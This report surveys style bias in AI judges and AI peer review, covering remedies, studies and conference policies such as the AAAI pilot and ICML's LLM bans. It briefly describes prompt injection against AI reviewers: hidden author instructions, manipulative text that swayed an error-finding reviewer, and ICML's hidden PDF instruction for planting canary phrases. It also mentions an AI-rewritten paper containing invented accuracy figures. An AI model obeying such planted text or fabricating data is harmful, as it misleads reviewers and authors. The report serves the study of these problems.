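An instruction to ignore style can work only if the model recognises what counts as style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not recognise confident wording as style. When they told it to give weight to writing style, it began to favour native phrasing strongly, but its preference for assured papers didn't grow. It scored the assured version higher on 27 percent of papers and the tentative one higher on 7 percent, compared with 36 and 4 percent under the ordinary instructions. The model may treat confident wording as information about the research, in which case telling it to ignore style would not correct the preference. The shorter instructions they tried also left the preference in place, but none told the reviewer to disregard confidence.

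### Making the judge reason first

A judge that has to analyse two answers before choosing might rely less on its first impression. Soumik tested this with pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. The bias score was the share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both models still strongly preferred formatted answers.

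Soumik also combined step-by-step reasoning with scores on five criteria and ran each comparison in both orders, which doubled the number of requests. Claude's agreement with human preferences on an ordinary benchmark rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, the largest gain on that benchmark, but its formatting bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have missed the increase in bias.

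The combined method also did badly on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. It lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, probably in part because the method declares a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the winner. Reasoning alone worked better there, raising Claude's accuracy from 74 to 87 percent. All five judges are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

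Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before deciding whether a Python program worked. A comment claiming that the code was correct raised the share of incorrect programs the judge accepted by 11.7 percentage points under the ordinary instructions, but by 6.7 points with test cases. The effect of long random variable names fell from 11.7 to 7.4 points. However, accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 percent, mainly because the judge rejected more correct ones.

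*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that irrelevant cues in the prompt could change AI judges' decisions about identical code, sometimes enough to change which AI model ranked higher. Running tests on the code would be a stronger check, but this isn't always possible.

### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleExtractor, a small model that examines a research idea before the judge scores it. It doesn't score or rewrite the idea, and the judge itself stays unchanged, or "frozen". The process has four steps:

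1. The extractor labels the style, for example as verbose.
2. It estimates how far the text is from a neutral presentation.
3. It writes a warning, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration.
4. The judge reads the idea together with this note and scores it.

The quiz proposal promised to prove its benefit beyond doubt. The note to the judge might describe this style as overconfident and far from neutral, and include an instruction not to give credit for the certainty.

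During training, one judge receives an ideal note and another receives the extractor's note. If $P_T(y)$ and $P_S(y)$ are the probabilities that these two judges give to a possible evaluation $y$, the extractor learns to reduce

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T \parallel P_S) = \sum_y P_T(y)\,\ln\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two judges behave identically. Suppose the judge with the ideal note gives a score of 6 with probability 0.8 and a 7 with probability 0.2, while the other judge is equally likely to give either. The divergence is then 0.19, and training would push the extractor towards notes that bring the second judge's probabilities closer to 0.8 and 0.2.

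Ji and colleagues tested the extractor with SciStyleBench, their set of ideas written in different styles. The table averages each judge's results across runs with and without background literature. A lower Style Bias Index means scores change less with style, and a higher Adversarial Win Rate means the judge more often prefers a strong idea written plainly to a weak one written persuasively.

| Judge | Index, alone | Index, with extractor | Win rate, alone | Win rate, with extractor |
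|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.899 |

The extractor improved every judge's win rate, but Llama accounts for more than half of the average gain. Without Llama, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.88. The average Style Bias Index fell slightly, but it rose for the two larger judges, whose scores varied more with style when they used the extractor.

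Both results could occur if the warnings made judges mark down persuasive language. In the win-rate test, the strong idea is always written plainly, so a judge that penalised all rhetoric would score perfectly. This seems to have happened when Ji and colleagues had a general-purpose language model write the notes instead. Qwen3.5-4B then chose the strong, plain idea every time, but its Style Bias Index doubled to 1.28 and it became much worse at recognising differences in substance. Adding pairs with a strong idea in grand language and a weak one in plain language to the test would reveal this overcorrection.

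The trained extractor probably helped judges recognise substance, not just penalise rhetoric. It raised the Substance Recognition Rate, the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance scored higher, from 0.504 to 0.759. Just asking the judges to consider style before scoring hardly helped. The win rate rose only to 0.571, and the Style Bias Index rose slightly, to 0.581.

It isn't clear whether the extractor would recognise a style it wasn't trained on. Ji and colleagues don't report testing it on styles left out of its training. DeepSeek-V3 alone wrote the benchmark's versions, so the extractor may have learned that model's way of sounding grand or overconfident. None of the styles is built around unnecessary equations or citations. If the extractor labelled such text as neutral, the judge would get no useful warning and might even trust the text more. Authors and training software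 could also move towards styles the extractor misses.

### Rewriting every submission in neutral prose

If every paper had the same style, style couldn't give any of them an advantage. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before comparing answers, which is easy because a program can delete headings and bold type without changing the words. Neutralising the wording is harder. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to detect who contributed the ideas in a peer review, does this with instructions to remove first-person language, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and to aim for sentences of 12 to 25 words.

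Removing hedges can change a text's meaning. The plain report of the invented quiz study included a warning that the gap "may be due to chance". Without "may", the sentence would mean that the gap is due to chance, which the data don't show either. A careful rewriter would have to decide which hedges are unnecessary and which are part of the finding, which takes much of the judgement the reviewer is supposed to provide.

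Models also weaken claims that are supported. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rewrites softened 71 percent of the claims that a judge had labelled overstated or contradicted, but also 35 percent of those labelled supported. If an AI reviewer penalises hedging, the extra caution could lower some authors' scores for results they had reported accurately.

Short texts are easier to simplify safely than full papers. People who checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' plain versions judged that 38 had kept the original substance. Rewriting a full paper creates far more chances for error, and its authors would be judged on text they hadn't written. They might have to check every rewrite before review.

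No published experiment appears to have tested neutral rewriting as a remedy for style bias in paper reviews. A direct test would use a neutral rewriter on the confident and tentative versions of the same papers, then have the reviewer score the results. The remedy would work if the score gap disappeared and the reviewer could still tell good papers from bad ones as well as before.

### Asking narrower questions

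A judge's answer may depend less on wording if the question is more specific. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tested this on judges that grade peer reviews rather than papers. It used 674 human reviews and 4,044 rewrites that kept their criticisms and recommendations but changed the wording. Three graduate students compared 50 rewrites with their originals, and 94 percent of the time they judged that both versions would give an author equivalent feedback.

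GPT-5 mini graded the reviews on 29 measures, and the rewriting significantly shifted the scores on 23 of them. Scores for broad impressions changed the most. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, while a rating of analytical depth fell by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Seven measures passed a stability test, and most of these concerned specific content, such as the number of actionable insights or whether the review criticised the paper's methods.

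A measure passed that test if its average shift was small compared with how much the shifts varied from review to review, so individual scores could still change considerably. This also allowed more erratic measures a larger average shift. The number of actionable insights passed with an average change of −0.3, although the standard deviation of the changes was 5.8. Specific questions may therefore remove a consistent bias without making a judge reliable.

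The results still support scoring particular features separately, as Walsh and Ivan's system did with student answers, though a checklist can miss what matters most about an unusual paper.

### Looking for errors before scoring

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should focus on checking papers for errors rather than imitating human reviews. Its system reads a paper three times. It outlines the main ideas, then examines the evidence and looks for weaknesses, and only then writes a review and gives a score. A separate model summarises the appendix, and another can search the literature.

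To test the system, they planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers. A language model mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods supported one another. The closer a contradiction was to a main claim on this map, the more severe they considered it. For example, reversing the conclusion that quizzes raise test scores would count as more severe than changing a minor detail of how the researchers gave the quizzes.

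The system detected more than 70 percent of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Detection rates generally fell for contradictions further from the main claims. Part of the advantage came from using Claude Sonnet 4, since a simpler system also improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same model. The system also had four attempts, and one correct review was enough for a detection.

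It did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the acknowledged error in 26 percent of cases and matched the error exactly in 16 percent. The best competing systems reached 18 and 9 percent. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. Also, 34 percent of the planted contradictions that people checked didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding text, which made them easier to notice.

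A system that detects more weaknesses can still make incorrect criticisms. In one trial, researchers submitted their own papers and agreed with 56 of the 82 criticisms they rated (68 percent). Researchers aren't neutral judges of their own work, but some of the criticisms they rejected were probably wrong. The basic system cost about $0.50 per review, and a literature search added almost $1.

Looking for errors first could reduce style bias by making the reviewer examine the evidence before choosing a score. Teo and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they didn't compare the same error in plain and impressive prose. A reviewer can also find a serious flaw and still recommend the paper, so the score has to reflect what the reviewer found. Text added to papers to sway AI reviewers strongly influenced many of the system's reviews, and the system noticed the manipulation in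 only 8 of 50 papers.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models can cancel out errors that vary from model to model, but not a preference they all share. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, all six models preferred confidently worded papers to tentative ones, by between 0.14 and 0.78 points. If a conference averaged their scores, the gap would still be 0.40 points. Averaging would reduce the random variation in a paper's score from about 0.7 points for a typical model to 0.3, assuming the models' random errors were unrelated.

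The five reviewers in Li, Wang and colleagues' study came from four companies, and they too generally preferred bolder claims about novelty, evidence and scope. The gaps in the results table are averages across all five, so they show what a panel of these models would do. The reviewers agreed less about which papers gained from rewriting. Averaging their scores would remove some of that variation, which could make individual decisions fairer even if the overall preference remained.

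Majority voting can make a shared preference stronger. If five judges each independently choose the formatted answer 80 percent of the time when two answers have the same content, the majority will choose it 94 percent of the time. Soumik cites earlier work by Ma and colleagues in which adding perspectives amplified some biases, though other studies found that diverse panels made judgements more reliable.

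Choosing a less biased judge can work better than adding more judges. In Soumik's formatting test, GPT-4o had a bias score of 0.10, while the average for all five judges was 0.53. A conference would need to test for each kind of bias separately, because a model with little formatting bias may still favor confident wording.

Panels are more useful for finding errors, because one model can catch what the others miss, as in the test with psychology papers. But each extra model adds cost and may add false alarms.

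### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof full of symbols can look rigorous and still be wrong. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Confident wording can't help an invalid step pass, because the program checks only the code.

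AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians. That left about 400 for readers to check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, unless the statement being proved contained the same error.

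Someone must therefore confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Consider

$$a - b \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b$$

This is false for ordinary whole numbers, since 3 − 5 is −2. But if the code declares $a$ and $b$ to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and the statement is true. A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist.

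Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because an expert can skip hundreds of lines and read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. In advanced mathematics, though, those definitions can be long and technical. If a conference asked an LLM judge to compare them with the paper, the judge would have to interpret the paper's prose, so wording could influence the result again.

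A conference would also need to run the code itself. An AI reviewer that only reads the claim that a proof "has been checked in Lean" is in much the same position as the judges that accepted faulty programs because a comment called them correct.

Even a valid proof of the right statement may not support a paper's main claim. Lean could have exposed the error in the proof published with Adam, but it could not have shown that the theorem was irrelevant to neural networks.

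## How conferences and journals use AI reviews, and the safeguards they have tried

Conferences and journals have mostly tried to limit the influence of AI reviews rather than correct their biases. The largest official trial gave every paper a review that was labelled as AI-generated and had no score. Other venues restrict how reviewers may use chatbots, but many reviewers ignore the restrictions. No venue appears to have published a test of whether its AI reviewer judges a paper differently when the paper is reworded.

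### How much AI reviewing there is

The best-known estimate of AI use in peer reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that the software labelled 15,899 reviews from the ICLR 2026 round as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

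To measure false alarms, Pangram ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled about 1 in 10,000 of them as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, so very few of the 15,899 are likely to be entirely human work. But this test doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes a human review polished by a model for a generated one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which found that they often labelled such polished reviews as AI-written. Some of the 21 percent may therefore be reviews that a person wrote and a model reworded.

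The label also doesn't show whether the reviewer or the AI chose the score, which matters most for style bias. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That may be right, but the scores could also be higher because lenient reviewers use AI more often.

ICLR ran two AI-text detectors of its own but considered them too inaccurate to justify automatic penalties. It told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, which reviews both detectors had labelled as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could treat the label as one possible sign of a poor review.

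More recently, Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on a sample of ICML 2026 reviews. It classed 52.2 percent of the reviews as human-written for papers under a ban on LLMs, and 37.0 percent for papers whose reviewers could make limited use of them. The remainder includes mixed reviews, so it is comparable with Emi's "more than half" and not with the 21 percent.

No one appears to have published an equivalent figure for the current ICLR round. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts the number of submissions at 60,000, about three times as many as in the previous round. If that is correct, reviewers have a stronger reason to use AI.

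### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

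The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Senior committee members could read them when choosing which papers would go on to a second phase. Authors could reply to the AI review before the final discussion, but apparently only if their paper reached the second phase. A mistaken criticism could therefore have counted against a paper rejected in the first phase without its authors being able to answer it.

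AAAI was probably wise to leave out scores. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language research conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. AAAI's system also used GPT-5, though with a much more elaborate procedure. But a review without a score can still be biased, because a paper's wording could affect which strengths and weaknesses the model mentions.

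AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both human and AI, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows eight of the nine differences, with positive numbers favouring AI:

| Criterion | Difference |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
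| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The 5,834 responses came from volunteers. Ordinary reviewers supplied about two thirds of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied about two thirds of the ratings of human reviews. The differences in ratings may therefore partly reflect authors' annoyance with the people who had scored their papers. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

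Of all respondents, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent said the AI review caught a problem that a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4 percent said it missed something a person would probably have noticed. Although the AI reviews gave no score, they changed how 13.8 percent of committee members evaluated the paper.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. Style may influence these judgments most, because no calculation can settle how novel a paper is. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, bolder claims of novelty raised AI reviewers' scores by about half a point.

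### Why the survey can't detect style bias

Each respondent saw a review of only one version of a paper, so nobody could tell whether the AI's praise or criticism would have changed with the paper's wording.

A review's style can also affect how people rate it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Some AAAI respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews, but they could still have taken length as a sign of thoroughness.

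AAAI's other tests also don't show whether wording affects the reviews. The full system detected 63.9 percent of 783 errors planted in published papers, compared with 42.9 percent for a single request to the model. Detection ranged from 44.8 percent for errors about significance to 76.4 percent for errors of correctness. But the researchers didn't put the same error into plainly and confidently worded versions of a paper. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also lists pre-launch checks of whether repeated reviews agreed and whether the system resisted manipulation, but it doesn't list a comparison of differently worded versions.

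### ICML's two policies

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025 but offered two policies in 2026. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft a review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4 percent of papers.

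To enforce the ban, ICML hid an instruction in each PDF for any LLM reading it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 were required to review because they had submitted their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

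Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly catches careless copying. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, even though the survey excluded those already caught. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted to at least one forbidden use.

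Authors who choose a ban therefore can't be sure that only people will judge their papers. An area chair can give less weight to an AI review that is labelled, so one that appears under a person's name is also harder to correct for.

Kim and colleagues used the two policies for a randomised experiment. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they moved 1,686 to the conservative one. The moved papers had an average score of 3.31 on a six-point scale and an acceptance rate of 27.0 percent, compared with 3.32 and 26.5 percent for the others. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

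This is more reassuring about the policy than about AI reviews. Pangram's detector classed 58.8 percent of the reviews of moved papers as human-written, against 37.0 percent for the others, so the policy changed only about a fifth of the reviews. The margin of error allows for a rise of about 0.05 points in the average score. If that rise came entirely from the changed reviews, they would have been about a quarter of a point more generous on average. Many of them probably came from reviewers who had only polished their own text, which shouldn't affect the score.

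Equal average scores could also hide a style bias, because confident papers might gain as much as tentative ones lose. Researchers could use the same data to measure how heavily each paper hedges and check whether hedging is more strongly associated with lower scores under the permissive policy. Because the papers that moved were chosen at random, a clear difference would be good evidence that the policy caused it.

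### Other trials

NeurIPS 2026 designed an experiment on how reviewers work with an LLM. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work without an LLM, with open-ended access to one, or with more structured guidance on using it. The system records every exchange, which could show whether reviewers adopt the LLM's assessment of a paper. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, but their ratings might again favour longer or more polished reviews. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published results yet.

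CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting several AI tools for its 2027 round while keeping people responsible for the reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*). Since July 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has been experimenting with adding one AI review to the human reviews of each submission. The AI review assesses only whether the paper is sound, which avoids asking a model about novelty and significance. However, AI reviewers also gave tentatively worded papers lower marks for soundness.

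Publishers can also use AI to examine reviews instead of papers. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* describes a tool from the Institute of Physics Publishing that compares peer reviews with each other. The publisher piloted it on about 500,000 reviews.

### Why no ban reaches ordinary rewording

Some authors have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. According to Baumann and colleagues, most conferences forbid this and reject papers that do it. Ordinary rewording doesn't break these rules, because it hides nothing and conferences such as ICML and ICLR let authors use LLMs to improve their writing.

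A ban on rewording would have to distinguish edits that help readers from edits that raise an AI reviewer's score, and one edit can do both. Deleting an unnecessary "perhaps", for example, makes a sentence clearer and may also raise the score. Banning all AI editing would be unfair to people who write in a second language, and authors could still make the same changes by hand.

Detectors can't show why an author used AI, so they don't solve this problem. NeurIPS (2026) found that 273 of 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, got the highest possible score on Pangram's detector. NeurIPS says the score means that AI-generated text appears throughout a paper, not that AI wrote every word. A venue that rejected papers because of this score would be judging them by their wording.

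Existing rules cover some of the worst results of automated rewriting. ICLR forbids fabricated data, so the invented accuracy figures that Baumann and colleagues found in one rewritten paper would break its rules, although ICLR could enforce them only if someone noticed the fabrication.

### Asking the authors

Another safeguard is to check whether authors understand what they have submitted. In September 2026, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, described inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that the journal already planned to reject without full review. According to TMLR, most of the authors couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

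From January 2027, TMLR will require automated interviews for some submissions before full review. The journal's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) states that the questions follow principles from research on educational assessment, and that an experiment with human participants has tested the system.

An interview can reveal that an author understands less than the paper's writing suggests. In an interview about the quiz study, an editor could ask what $\Delta$ measures and whether a difference of 3 points could be chance. But Shah's ten papers already looked weak, and without interviews about good papers we can't tell how often competent authors would fail because of nerves or poor English. Interviews can also miss an unsound paper if its authors understand it well. And if a language model marks the answers, it could be biased by style, as AI judges were when they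 penalised informal and non-native wording in student essays.

### Which uses are most exposed

The risk from style bias depends mostly on whether a person is likely to catch the mistakes it causes. From least to most exposed, the main uses are:

| Use of AI | How style bias could do harm | Test it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback to authors | Authors polish the prose and leave the flaws | Experts compare drafts from before and after, without knowing which is which |
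| Error lists that people verify | Confident prose hides an error, so it never reaches the list | The same planted errors in plain and confident versions |
| Advisory reviews | The wording changes which criticisms people read | Two versions of each paper, with chairs deciding after reading the AI review of one |
| Screening | A sound paper fails before anyone reads it | Rejection rates for sound papers in each style |
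| Scores that decide | The wording changes the outcome directly | Score shifts and decision flips in each style, with and without planted flaws |

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback that reviewers and chairs never see (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). In an earlier trial at ICML, which covered about 4,500 papers, 31 percent of responding authors with experimental results said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. New experiments are a substantive change, although the figure is self-reported. The tool accepts each paper only once, so authors cannot use it to test successive versions. They can still do that with other models, and the feedback would become riskier if a similar model later scored the papers.

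Error lists work best when a person can check each item quickly. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI system to compare the claims in 100 papers with their code. Researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and another 8.3 percent trivial. ICLR's tool for finding invented references made many more false accusations, but at least three people examined every flagged paper before the conference rejected any. Checking the AI's findings removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors that the AI missed.

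Even an AI reviewer used only for screening can do significant damage. Suppose its scores for ordinary papers have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a conference rejects the lowest fifth unread. If heavy hedging lowers a paper's score by 0.4 points, as it roughly did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a third of heavily hedged papers of the same quality would fall below the cutoff. A second check by a person would help only if it covered the rejected papers.

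Baumann and colleagues note that a few experimental venues already use fully automated AI reviewers. Before a larger conference let AI scores decide which papers to accept, it would need to test how many decisions change with writing style at its own threshold, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. If noise typically makes two scores for the same paper differ by 0.7 points, a basic comparison of two styles would need about 400 papers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 points. Reviewing both versions of each paper would cost less than $800 at AAAI's price. Most of the remaining cost would be experts' time to confirm that both versions make the same claims.
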